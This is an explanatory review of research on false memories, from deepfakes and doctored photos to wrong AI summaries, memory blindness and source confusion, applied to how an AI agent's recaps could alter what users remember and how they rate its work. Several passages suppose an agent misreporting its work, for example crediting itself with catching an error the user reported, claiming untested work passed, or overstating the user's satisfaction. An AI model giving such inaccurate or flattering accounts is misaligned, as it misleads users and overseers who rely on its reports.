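| *Captain Marvel* with Charlize Theron | 70 | 75 |
| *Indiana Jones* with Chris Pratt | 44 | 42 |
| *The Matrix* with Will Smith | 45 | 39 |
| *The Shining* with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 39 | 40 |

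The deepfake made no significant difference for any of the films. Murphy and colleagues report an average false-memory rate of 49%, but this is generous because it includes people who claimed only to have heard of the remake and leaves out those who were unsure. The study also had no control group to show how many people would claim to know an invented film without reading about it first.

These problems affect the 49% more than the comparison between text and video. If anything, the scoring favoured the deepfakes, because it counted people who reported having seen clips of the remake, and everyone in the deepfake condition had just watched one. The deepfakes still had no measurable advantage. After the researchers revealed that some of the films might be fake, participants rated how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. The invented films averaged 29 with a deepfake and 30 without,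 while real films averaged 71 with a clip and 62 without.

The quality of the deepfakes may not explain this result, because the most convincing clip, the one from *Indiana Jones*, misled no more people than the description alone. But participants rated the deepfakes as only moderately convincing, with averages between 50 and 72 out of 100, and video generators have improved since 2023. A 2021 study by Murphy and Flynn had found much the same with invented news stories presented as text, text with a photo, or deepfakes. According to *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, that study measured both whether people formed false memories and how vivid those memories were, and deepfakes did not reliably produce more false memories than the simpler formats.

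### Realism or suggestion?

These results make more sense if false memories come mainly from suggestions that give people something to imagine, and pictures help only when they make the imagining easier. Realism explains the results less well. The deepfakes misled no more people than a two-sentence description, and the balloon photo did no better than the text. The class photo increased false memories even though it did not show the prank.

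Two experiments with doctored video suggest the opposite. Wade and Laney describe the first, in which Nash and Wade (2007) filmed people playing a computer gambling game and later falsely accused them of taking money they should have returned. They told some participants that video evidence existed and showed others a recording doctored to replace a green tick on the screen with a red cross. Almost everyone who watched the recording confessed. Over 70% also told someone who was secretly working with the researchers that they had made the mistake. In the second experiment, from 2010, the doctored video showed a fellow participant cheating. According to Murphy and colleagues, people who watched it were three times as likely as those who had only heard that a video existed to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating.

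A confession or a signature doesn't prove that people remember an act, since they may only be accepting what a recording shows. The results also suggest that realism might matter more when a claim is hard to believe. A remake of *Indiana Jones* is easy to believe in, so a sentence about it is enough. Most people would not take a stranger's word that they had mishandled money two hours earlier, but a video can overcome that doubt. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments varied both the plausibility of the claim and how people encountered it.

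An AI agent's account of its own work is usually plausible, so a false sentence in a recap might mislead a user about earlier work as much as a doctored screenshot would.

### Phone cameras and people's own photos

In 2002, making the balloon photos required someone trained in Photoshop. Phones and photo apps from Google, Apple and Samsung now include AI tools that remove or change parts of a picture in a few steps. Some edits happen as the phone takes the picture. Google's "Best Take" feature can combine the best parts of several shots, so a group photo may show a moment that never quite happened. Pataranutaporn and colleagues imagine a phone that automatically removes bystanders from a photo of what turns out to be a crime scene, without keeping the original. When giving evidence as a witness, the photographer could later rely on that picture without knowing that people had been removed.

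People also deliberately edit their own photos. For *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues invited 12 people in Australia to bring personal photos from about one, five and ten years earlier and change them with an AI tool. Participants cared more about matching how the event had felt than about accuracy. They changed surroundings freely but objected to edits that affected a person's identity, especially the face. In the 2025 experiment, edits to the surroundings in still photos raised false memories by 15.3 points, so changes people consider harmless may still affect what they remember.

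Wu and colleagues interviewed their participants about the experience but did not test how accurate their memories were. Someone who removes a stranger from a holiday photo knows at the time that the stranger was there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people eventually forget making such edits, and that the photo could then mislead them as if someone else had changed it. They propose an experiment comparing people who edit a picture themselves with people who see someone else's edit.

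## Do wrong AI summaries change what people remember seeing?

AI tools now summarise meetings, medical records and police recordings, often for people who were there. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno, of Georgetown University and the University of Washington, studied what happens when such a summary is wrong. They first counted the errors that ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Gemini made in describing a short video. They then showed people the video and had them read a summary a day or two later. When the summary named the wrong road sign, 44.8% of readers picked the correct sign on a test, compared with 83.6% when the summary named the correct one. The false summary caused some of this gap, but the accurate one probably added to it by reminding people of the sign or telling them about it.

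### Twenty summaries of one accident

Sim and colleagues modelled their videos on the stop-sign experiment of 1978. Their two 25-second animations, made in Grand Theft Auto V, show a red car turning right at a corner and knocking down a pedestrian, who later gets up. The corner has a stop sign in one video and a yield sign in the other. Each chatbot summarised each video five times, for a total of 20 summaries. According to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, the prompt was neutral and asked for at least 300 words covering everything important.

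All 20 summaries contained errors. TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge* reports 7 to 21 per summary, which presumably includes omissions. On average, the summaries left out 51.6%, or nearly ten, of the 19 central details the researchers had listed from the video. Nineteen summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and some said there was no pedestrian.

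The two chatbots left out about the same amount but made different mistakes:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Central details omitted, on average | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Summaries with a critical inaccuracy | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Summaries with invented elements | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Gemini tended to confuse the direction of a turn or the order of events. ChatGPT invented reckless manoeuvres, other vehicles and passers-by.

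These are poor results, but all 20 summaries describe almost the same 25 seconds of animation. A chatbot that has trouble with this clip will probably have the same trouble five times, so the 20 summaries are much weaker evidence than summaries of 20 different videos would be. They also don't show how well chatbots summarise text, such as a conversation or a log of an agent's work.

Anyone who had watched the accident would probably notice if a summary left out the collision, and might then doubt the rest of it, as people did in Loftus's experiment after noticing that the wallet's colour was described wrongly. For the second part of the study, the researchers inserted a less obvious error into the text themselves.

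### One changed road sign

The analysis covered 328 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants watched one of the videos and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a 21-sentence summary by ChatGPT. Half read a version with the correct sign, and half read one in which the researchers had swapped in the other sign. The summary appeared one sentence at a time, and readers had to wait at least a second before moving on, so few of them can have skipped the sign. The researchers then asked them to answer from their memory of the video, not from the summary, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*.

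The two groups' accuracy differed by 38.8 percentage points. With about 164 people in each group, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the summary influenced people's answers.

In the misled group, 55.2% answered wrongly. That is about 90 people, or 28% of the whole sample, and some of them would have been wrong without reading anything. These figures don't support TecnoAndroid's conclusion that more than half of the sample ended up with an implanted false memory.

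### How much of the gap is harm?

The experiment had no control group, because everyone read a summary that named one of the two signs. The 83.6% therefore comes from a consistent condition, like the best-known figure from 1978, and is not a baseline.

We can still estimate how large the harm could be. Suppose 100 people watch the video and only 28 remember the sign a day or two later. Those 28 answer correctly regardless of the summary. Of the other 72, 39 trust the summary and 33 guess between the two signs, 17 of them correctly. Without a summary, all 72 guess, and 36 are right.

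| Group of 100 | Remember the sign | Right because of the summary | Right by guessing | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 28 | 39 | 17 | 84 |
| Misleading summary | 28 | 0 | 17 | 45 |
| No summary | 28 | 0 | 36 | 64 |

The first two totals match the real results almost exactly, yet in this example the false summary misled nobody who remembered the sign. The misinformation effect is 64 − 45, or 19 points, and the accurate summary accounts for the other 20 points. This example applies McCloskey and Zaragoza's 1985 argument to new numbers.

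Now suppose that 67 of the 100 remember the sign, and the other 33 ignore the summary and guess. The group scores 84 with or without the accurate summary. The misled group can score 45 only if the false summary misleads 39 of the people who remembered the sign, so the whole gap between the groups comes from the false summary making people less accurate.

If the test offered two signs to choose from, the misinformation effect therefore lies somewhere between 19 and 39 points, leaving aside sampling error. This assumes that people who have forgotten the sign believe a true summary and a false one equally readily, which is reasonable because they cannot tell them apart. With more answers on offer, the minimum is lower, because fewer of the people who had forgotten the sign would have guessed it without a summary:

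smallest misinformation effect = 38.8 ÷ number of answers offered

If there were three possible answers, the minimum would be about 13 points. The lower part of the range seems more likely, because the control group in the largest 1978 experiment had fallen to chance after two days, and participants here waited one or two days before reading the summary.

TecnoAndroid takes another result as a sign that people still had a visual memory of the accident and that the summary had rewritten it. Participants correctly answered 96.6% of the questions whose answers were not in the summary, such as what time of day the accident happened. This shows that they had paid attention to the video. But the time of day is visible throughout the video, whereas a road sign is easy to miss.

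An experiment on AI models had the comparison group that this one lacked. In *VisualTrust* (2026), eleven models answered questions about videos. Their average accuracy was 98.5% with an accurate claim on the screen, 90.1% with no claim and 51.9% with a misleading claim. Most of the 46.6-point gap between accurate and misleading claims came from the misleading ones, which lowered accuracy by 38.2 points compared with no claim. Accurate claims raised it by only 8.4 points because the models were usually right without them. People trying to recall a roadside sign from two days earlier have more to gain from an accurate summary.

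Even a precise figure for the misinformation effect would not show how many false memories people formed. To count those, the researchers would have had to ask participants where each answer came from, as Belli and colleagues did with their high school students. The published result also comes from a single test after the summary, so it does not support TecnoAndroid's claim that summaries can alter memory permanently.

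### Knowing that an AI wrote it

ChatGPT wrote all the summaries, but the researchers told some participants that an AI had written them and others that a professional human transcriber had. Among people who read about the wrong sign, 46.3% of those who believed an AI had written the summary answered correctly, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a person had. The difference was not statistically significant. Neither people's trust in AI nor how often they used chatbots was related to how well they resisted the false detail.

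This rules out a very large benefit from the label, but not a moderate one. If the misled group was split evenly, each half had about 82 people. The margin of error on the difference is then about 15 points either way, so a ten-point gain in accuracy from the label could have gone undetected.

It is also unclear why the label should have helped. The lawyer in Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment had an obvious reason to mislead, and participants in other studies received warnings that a text might contain errors. A label naming an AI as the author suggests neither a motive to mislead nor a risk of errors, and some readers may expect an AI to be more careful than a human transcriber.

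### Human checkers and police reports

In The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), Eiger worries that police departments may be using AI to summarise video "without rigorous testing". Organisations that use such tools usually rely on a person to catch mistakes. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some that police use, although the EU has postponed this requirement until December 2027. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override it and must know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

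Clubic's *L’IA vous fait croire à des événements qui n’ont jamais existé* overstates the case when it argues that participants in the Georgetown experiment knew about this risk and were misled anyway. The researchers told only some of them that the text came from an AI, and someone can know this without suspecting that the text is wrong.

The experiment reveals a problem with checking a summary against memory. The checker has to read the summary first, so when she tries to recall which sign was at the corner, she already has the wrong one in mind. Checking the summary against the recording instead avoids most of this problem.

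Police officers who use Draft One, a product of the American company Axon, are in a similar position. The software drafts a report about an incident the officer attended, and the officer then reviews it. Stanley (2026) explains in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* that Draft One works from audio from the officer's body camera. We can therefore infer little about how many errors it makes from the failure of ChatGPT and Gemini to describe a collision in a video.

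Some of those errors are too absurd for an officer to remember as real. OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) records a case in Heber City in which the software picked up the sound of a Disney film and reported that an officer had turned into a frog. An officer would much more easily accept a wrong street name or two events in the wrong order.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) doubted that officers would always review the drafts carefully. As one safeguard, Axon leaves blanks in the draft that the officer has to fill in. These may catch an officer who has not read the report at all, but they do little when an officer reads a plausible mistake and agrees with it. It is hard to know how often that happens because Draft One keeps no record of which parts the AI wrote and which the officer added, as the digital rights group EFF has complained.

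Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception of a police incident*, tested safeguards against misinformation in AI-generated police reports. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they judged it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Having participants actively look for errors in the report reduced these effects, as did showing them body-camera footage.

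The journal abstract describes the safeguards as "largely effective", but *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a conference poster, calls the protection "partial". So the safeguards probably left some of the effect. The participants had only read about the incident, whereas an officer who was there would have a richer memory to compare with the report, but might feel less need to watch the footage.

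### How an assistant's notes go wrong

An agent summarizing its own work often has an easier task than a chatbot describing a video, because much of the record is already text. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long project, developers have the model condense earlier parts of the session into notes. The model later works from these notes instead of the full record.

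*TRUSTMEM* (2026) distinguishes three errors that can occur at this point. The notes may omit key information, corrupt it by changing a detail, or contain a hallucination, a detail with no basis in the session or earlier notes. An AI judge checks for these errors by comparing the notes with the original text.

An omission in the notes can become a false statement in the recap. In the earlier example, an agent broke a user's spreadsheet on Monday and repaired it after she complained. Its notes might truthfully read "Fixed formula error in column D". When the model recaps the work from this note on Thursday, "I found and fixed a formula error" is a natural way to phrase it. The model doesn't need to be trying to look good to write this sentence, which wrongly credits the agent with noticing the fault that the user reported.

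Whether the missing complaint counts as an error depends on what the notes are for. In *TRUSTMEM*, notes may be concise, and the judge's test is whether an omission would probably cause a future assistant to answer incorrectly. Without the complaint, the notes still show which formula changed, but they give an incomplete account to someone rating the agent's work.

Nothing in such a note alerts the model to what is missing. *MemDoctor* (2026) deliberately created this kind of error by having an AI remove the answer to a question from an assistant's records. The AI was instructed to keep each edited record fluent and give no hint that something was gone. Real omissions can look the same, and they can accumulate because a model may condense its notes many times during a long project. If each rewrite kept 95% of the remaining details, only about 60% would be left after ten rewrites.

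*Homer* (2026) offers some evidence of how often the notes cause wrong answers. Homer is a system that answers questions about long videos from notes it has made. An AI judge traced 2,131 of its wrong answers to the first step that went wrong. Missing or insufficiently detailed notes accounted for over 80% of the errors on videos filmed from a robot's point of view and 77% of those on web videos. In 7% of the errors on robot videos and 12% of those on web videos, Homer had found enough evidence but mixed up details or added unsupported ones in its answer.

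These percentages are shares of the errors, so they do not show how often Homer was wrong, let alone how often an assistant misdescribes an earlier conversation. To estimate that, a test would also need to separate missing details from invented ones, because an assistant that admits it has no record of Monday's complaint does not give the user false post-event information, as it would by inventing a plausible story.

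Condensing a text can also make its claims too broad. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. One summary described a diabetes drug as an effective and safe treatment, where the original said it was "better than placebo". According to Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025), summaries by GPT-4 and Llama 2, an older model from Meta, were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to contain generalised conclusions. Summaries by the newer GPT-4o were nine times as likely, and those by Llama 3.3 were 39 times as likely. Models told to stay faithful to the source were about twice as likely to produce such conclusions as models simply asked for a summary.

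Developers have since released several generations of newer models, so these figures may no longer apply. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that summaries written by people were more faithful than those written by language models. An agent would make the same kind of mistake if it tested three files out of ten and then claimed in its recap that the tests had passed.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) gives examples of confused dates, invented values and misread task status in summaries of medical records. Such errors would be particularly misleading in an account of an agent's work. If the agent misread the status of its own tasks, its recap could present unfinished work as complete.

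A model can also fill a gap with what usually happens, much as Bartlett's readers did. In *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026), researchers had a language model turn sensor data from older people's homes into summaries for their families. One woman's summary included a Monday nap, although she had been at the doctor's. The researchers think the sensors had recorded some movement and the model inferred the nap from her regular schedule. The summary also got her yoga schedule wrong: she had not attended a class that was on the community calendar. She caught both mistakes and wrote to correct them to her son, who had not been there and could not have noticed them himself.

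## Can suggestion change how people remember and rate their own experiences?

The woman who corrected the summary of her week knew about the doctor's appointment because she had been there, whereas most participants in the experiments so far had only watched things happen to strangers. A person rating an agent's work has also taken part in the events she is asked about. She wrote the requests, read the replies and may have complained about a mistake, so she has more to remember than someone who saw a road sign for a few seconds, and more reason to object to an inaccurate account. Taking part doesn't always protect people from suggestion, though, since some people have accepted false accounts of their own childhoods.

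### Getting lost in a shopping mall

In the early 1990s, some psychologists worried that therapists were unintentionally leading patients to remember childhood abuse that had never happened. Experiments that changed a detail of an accident couldn't show whether suggestion can create a memory of an entire event, so Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to plant such a memory. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes the procedure of their 1995 study. A relative of each of 24 college students supplied true stories from the student's early childhood and explained where the family used to shop. The researchers combined three of these stories with a false one, in which the student got lost in a mall at about the age of five and cried until an elderly woman came to help. The relative confirmed that nothing like this had happened at that age. The students wrote down what they remembered of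 each story and later discussed all four in two interviews.

Six of the 24 students (25%) reported a false memory of getting lost. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 47%. Loftus and Pickrell claimed only to have shown that such memories are possible.

Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the study in Ireland with 123 people and published their plans in advance. One participant's false story had them running ahead to the sweets aisle in a branch of Dunnes Stores and losing their mother. The interviewers encouraged people who could not remember the event to keep trying, with prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you". False memories became more common at each stage:

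| Stage | Partial false memories | Full false memories | Share of participants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written booklet | 16 | 2 | 14.6 |
| First interview | 19 | 5 | 19.5 |
| Second interview | 33 | 10 | 35.0 |

One participant had earlier remembered nothing, but by the second interview could picture running down the stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman with grey hair and a navy skirt.

Before collecting data, Murphy and colleagues decided that a rate between 15% and 35% would count as a successful replication, so their result was at the top of that range. FORRT's atlas of replications lists only this replication in its entry for the original study, *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), and records it as successful.

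Neither study had a control group that went through the interviews without the false story, so there is no baseline rate to subtract. Getting lost in a shop is also common. Murphy and colleagues excluded 63 people, about a third of those who started, because a relative thought they might really have been lost, but other relatives may have forgotten a real incident. Three participants reported a memory at both the booklet stage and the end, and held on to it even after learning that the story was invented. Excluding them would lower the rate only from 35% to 33%.

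The figure also fits with other research. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by Scoboria and others, which pooled eight studies that tried to implant false memories of whole events. About 30% of participants formed one, and another 23% accepted the false event to some degree. Doctored childhood photographs have produced similar results for less common events, such as a balloon ride.

### Believing and remembering

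In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) argued that researchers had exaggerated how easily people form false memories, partly by treating beliefs as memories. Someone may believe that they visited New York at the age of two because they have seen the photos, without remembering the trip. Even a person who has a mental picture of an event may suspect that they imagined it. Brewin and Andrews therefore distinguished between believing that an event happened, having the experience of recollecting it, and being confident that the recollection is accurate. They reserved the term "full memory" for a recollection that the person trusts.

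By this standard, the results of implantation studies look more modest. On average, 47% of participants had some recollective experience of the false event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory of it. Brewin and Andrews also describe a study of nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. About two thirds of participants seemed to say they remembered the footage, but when researchers questioned them in more detail, 80% of these cases turned out to be beliefs. That leaves only about 13% of participants with a recollection.

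Murphy and colleagues found a similar difference when they asked participants, just before revealing the deception, whether they remembered getting lost. Only 14% said yes, less than half the rate the researchers had obtained by coding the interviews. Another 52% said they did not remember the event but believed it had happened. Two people coded each report, and their agreement was only moderate even after extensive training, mostly because full, partial and no memory were hard to tell apart.

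The false memories were also weaker than the real ones. Participants whom the researchers coded as having a false memory rated their willingness to testify about it in court at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for true events. After learning that one of the four stories was invented, 85% of all participants correctly identified it. Some may have done so by elimination, since their families often told many of the true stories.

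Andrews and Brewin later reanalysed the Irish data and concluded that only 4% of participants had developed false memories. According to *Still Lost in the Mall*, a reply to their reanalysis, they based this figure on findings that people with supposed false memories had reported only a quarter of the suggested details and that half of their reports could have been real memories. In *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, Tombs quotes Andrews as calling the reanalysis the first independent scrutiny of raw data from an implantation study.

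*Still Lost in the Mall* rejects the 4% figure and emphasises that memory is reconstructive. Someone who tries to imagine getting lost in Dunnes Stores will probably use real memories of the shop, perhaps including a time when they briefly lost sight of their mother. If they then conclude that they were lost on the day in the story, they have a false memory even though parts of it are true. It would also be strange to require them to recall most of the suggested details, because people remember few details of most real childhood events. But a vague image of a shop is weak evidence that someone remembers getting lost there. The 35% is therefore best read as the share of people who reported at least a fragment of the false event. The share who would say they remember it is closer to 14%.

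When someone gives a rating, belief may matter as much as memory, as in the example of the repaired spreadsheet. Murphy and colleagues argue that the consequences of false memories depend mainly on whether people themselves think they remember the event or believe it happened. But participants could reasonably believe the mall story, because they thought a parent or another older relative had vouched for it. An agent would need to have earned similar trust, or have a log that the user assumes is complete.

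Childhood memories are also old, but Discover's *When Trick Questions Become False Memories* describes a study of 249 soldiers that tested a more recent event. An interviewer gave them a short description of a New Year's Eve bombardment that had not taken place, including the sound of the explosion and the sight of gravel afterwards. Eight soldiers immediately said they remembered it. Of the other 241, 26% reported it on a questionnaire seven months later. The study used neither family testimony nor repeated attempts to imagine the attack. But the 26% also needs a baseline, because soldiers who had never heard the description might report the attack too if they confused it with a real one.

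### When people's own answers are altered

Suppose a user tells an agent on Monday that the first draft of a report was "usable, but too long". On Thursday the agent writes, "You were happy with the first draft." The agent has misstated her opinion, which she might be expected to know better than anyone. The closest laboratory experiments are on memory blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has altered their earlier account of an event and later remember the event as the altered account describes it.

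This research grew out of work on choice blindness. In the earliest published experiment, people looked at two photographed faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive, and the researcher used a card trick to hand them the other one. Many did not notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. In *Memory blindness*, Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues (2016) asked whether witnesses would also miss changes to their own statements, and whether those changes would affect what they remembered.

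In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, Cochran (2015) analysed data from 165 students who had watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales, such as how tall the thief was. After a delay, the students reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had moved by four points. A student who had put the thief's height at 5'10" might now read that they had said 6'0". To make sure the students took in the altered answers, Cochran asked follow-up questions about each. For example, after showing them the colour they had supposedly given for the thief's jacket, he asked what brand it was. Later they answered the original ten questions again.

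On average, the answers Cochran altered moved about one point towards the false version. Students changed 61% of these answers, and 81.5% of the changes were towards the false version, so about half of all altered answers moved that way. Students also changed 41% of the answers Cochran left alone, with changes equally likely in either direction. About 21% of answers would therefore have moved towards the false version without an alteration, so the alteration added about 29 percentage points.

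Comparing altered with unaltered answers probably overstates the effect, because the unaltered answers reminded students of what they had said, much as the consistent questions did in the stop-sign experiment. Cochran chose the direction of each alteration at random where the scale allowed it, so some alterations moved students closer to the truth. The experiment therefore shows that students changed their accounts, but not that the accounts became less accurate.

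Half of the students believed that they were reading another participant's answers. On one of Cochran's two measures, the alterations had a smaller effect when he presented the answers as the students' own, perhaps because some students noticed that they had said something else. The other measure showed no difference. So these results give no reason to think that a false claim about what people said misleads them more than a false claim about what happened.

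### How often do people notice?

It is hard to tell how many of Cochran's students noticed the alterations, because he only asked about suspicions at the end. Only 4% mentioned anything related to the study's purpose, but up to 36% may have suspected something. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, tested 54 people face to face, which made it easier to see when they objected. Participants watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with statements such as "The younger man wears a cap". While one experimenter kept them busy, another used hidden stickers to replace three of their answers. Participants then had to justify their supposed answers, and immediately afterwards filled in a second questionnaire about the film.

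Participants corrected 61% of the altered answers, usually because they assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, 72% of participants missed at least one alteration. When they missed one, their answer on the second questionnaire shifted towards the false version 68% of the time. By comparison, participants changed 19% of the answers that the experimenters had left alone.

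The 68% includes people who had been sure of an answer and now said they didn't know, which means they had lost their certainty without adopting the false version. The people who missed an alteration may also have been those who remembered that detail least well, and they might have changed their answers more often anyway. Because there was no delay, some may have repeated what they had just defended to seem consistent, although most participants had been willing to contradict their supposed answers a few minutes earlier.

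Participants missed small alterations more often than large ones. When they corrected an alteration, they did not always return to their original answer. The new mark was closer to the false one in 64% of corrections and further away in 19%. Similarly, a user who objects that she was not "happy" with the draft might settle on a milder criticism than the one she made on Monday.

In other experiments, people notice far more of the changes to their answers. Stille and colleagues describe a study in which participants answered questions about their own past violations of social norms, and researchers later altered some of the answers. Participants missed only 10% of the changes. They may have been more suspicious because the experimenter left the room with the questionnaire for ten minutes, but people may also know more about their own behaviour than about a film.

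Studies conflict on whether suggestion can change which face people identify. In the second experiment by Cochran and colleagues, participants picked a thief from a line-up of six men, then were shown a different man and asked to explain why they had chosen him. Psychonomic Society's *Mistaking a murderer* reports that almost half noticed the switch, and only 13% of these people later changed their choice. Among those who missed it, Stille and colleagues report that 54% chose differently on the second line-up. Of those who changed, 57% picked the man they had wrongly been shown, which is about 31% of everyone who missed the switch. But in similar film experiments by Anna Sagana and others, participants missed the switch at most 6% of the time. A day later, only two of 37 made a different choice, and neither picked the man from the switch.

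The rate at which people miss false versions of what they said varies. They seem to catch large alterations and ones that concern their own conduct, which should offer some protection to a user who made a serious complaint. A slight change to something she said in passing would be harder to catch. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* points out that people can miss a switch just minutes after making a choice, so forgetting is only part of the explanation.

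### From altered answers to altered ratings

A rating expresses a judgment, so a recording can't settle it the way it could settle the facts in a witness statement. In *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) had people without a clinical disorder rate their psychological symptoms and then misinformed them about two of the ratings. According to Cochran's summary, the checklist had 90 items, each rated from 0 (not at all) to 4 (all the time). The researchers raised the two ratings by two points and asked participants to elaborate on them. Someone who had reported occasional unpleasant thoughts might have to explain why they had them all the time.

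Most participants (63%) accepted both false ratings. When they filled in the checklist again, both straight away and a week later, they scored those two symptoms higher than the control symptoms. Participants who had noticed the misinformation did not. The two groups had reported similar symptoms at the start, so the difference probably did not exist before the experiment. But participants' groups depended on whether they noticed the misinformation, and those who accepted the false ratings may have been less sure of how they felt.

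A later paper, *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation*, compared raising symptom ratings with lowering them. In the first experiment, 60 students each discussed one inflated and one deflated rating. About 82% accepted the inflated rating and 67% the deflated one. Some days later, they tended to report more of the symptom whose rating the researchers had inflated. After a second experiment with subtler misinformation, Merckelbach, Dalsklev and colleagues concluded that upward changes affect people's reports more than downward ones. This may not hold for satisfaction scores, because a higher symptom rating means something is worse. People could be accepting higher numbers more readily, or they could be accepting bad news more readily. These explanations have opposite implications for an agent that exaggerates how pleased a user was.

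Participants may also go along with a false rating because they don't want to contradict a researcher. *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of 80 university students that tried to reduce this pressure. The researchers presented the tests as trials of an algorithm in development and encouraged students to raise any concerns about it. A computer program delivered the false feedback, which makes this study the most similar to software misquoting its user. The Association reports that pressure from an authority figure can strengthen the effect but is not its only cause.

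Suggestion can also change people's preferences. Cochran describes a 2013 experiment by Petter Johansson and others, in which people saw 15 pairs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each. For some pairs, the researchers then handed them the rejected face as if they had chosen it. When people saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time for pairs that hadn't been switched and 57% of the time for pairs that had. They also rated rejected faces as more attractive after hearing that they had chosen them.

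The experiment doesn't show that anyone's memory had changed, because the researchers asked which face people preferred now, not which one they had chosen before. People may have inferred their preference from the choice they believed they had made. Similarly, a user might give work a higher score after reading that she had liked it, even if she could still recall her complaints when asked.

Linda Henkel and Mara Mather's 2007 experiment, which Cochran also describes, did involve memory. People chose between two options that each had good and bad features, such as a car with good handling but high mileage and one with a powerful engine but no warranty. A week later, the researchers told them which option they had chosen, sometimes falsely. People then attributed more of the good features to the option they believed they had chosen, whether or not they had, and did the same with features that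 had not been on either list. A false statement about a decision can therefore make people remember the supposedly chosen option more favourably, even if it mentions none of the option's qualities. An agent that wrongly writes "you decided to go with my version" might have this effect.

### Advertising and food

In 1999, the marketing researcher Kathryn Braun reported an experiment in which participants tasted orange juice and some of them then saw advertisements for it. Those who saw the advertisements remembered the juice as tasting better than it had. This is closer to asking people for a delayed rating than to asking them about a road sign, because the advertisements changed their memory of how good the juice had been.

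A recap that praises the work could have the same effect as the advertisements. However, a user can reopen a spreadsheet to judge it again, which is impossible with a sip of juice she has already swallowed. She relies more on memory when she rates something the spreadsheet does not show, such as how often she had to repeat an instruction.

False memories can also influence what people do. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which false memories of unpleasant experiences with particular foods changed what people ate. In many of these studies, researchers give participants false feedback that they probably had a certain experience with a food as children. Daniel Bernstein and others found in 2015 that people who believed such an event had happened changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it.

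Brewin and Andrews urge caution about how much people come to believe in studies of this type. Participants usually rate how likely it is that the event happened, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did happen). False feedback slightly raises the average rating, which generally stays in the lower half of the scale. A rise from 2 to 3 means that someone who was fairly sure the event had not happened is now slightly less sure. The average can rise only slightly even when a minority became convinced, but a change in the average does not show that most participants formed a false belief, let alone a false memory.

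### Who had the idea?

People also misremember their work with AI when nobody misleads them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people suggest solutions to everyday and social problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant produced 40 short ideas and then a sentence explaining each one. For half of the ideas and half of the sentences, they had to paste in the words of a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They wrote the rest alone, which gave all four combinations of human and AI ideas and sentences.

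About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with 20 that they had never seen. If they remembered working on a solution, they had to say whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and then answer the same question about the sentence. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how often people were right, in percent:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
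|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| AI | Participant | 37.7 | 79.0 |
| Participant | AI | 64.0 | 80.0 |
| AI | AI | 79.3 | 89.2 |

The 37.7% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so forgetting alone can't explain it. When the AI supplied the idea and the participant wrote the sentence, participants claimed the idea as their own about 62% of the time.

Source monitoring can explain this error. Participants remembered working on the idea and putting it into words, and that effort could easily feel like having thought of it. People usually recognise things they produced better than things they didn't, which is called the generation effect. But Zindulka and colleagues point out that producing something can make its source harder to remember when a person's own contributions resemble someone else's.

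The low figure may partly reflect bad inferences from the text rather than memory alone. The test showed participants the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of them said they had used cues such as grammar or tone to work out the source. Someone who recognised their own style might conclude that the idea was theirs too. This strategy works only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, which matches the pattern in the table. People looking back at a finished document see the same misleading cues, so the error could also occur outside the laboratory.

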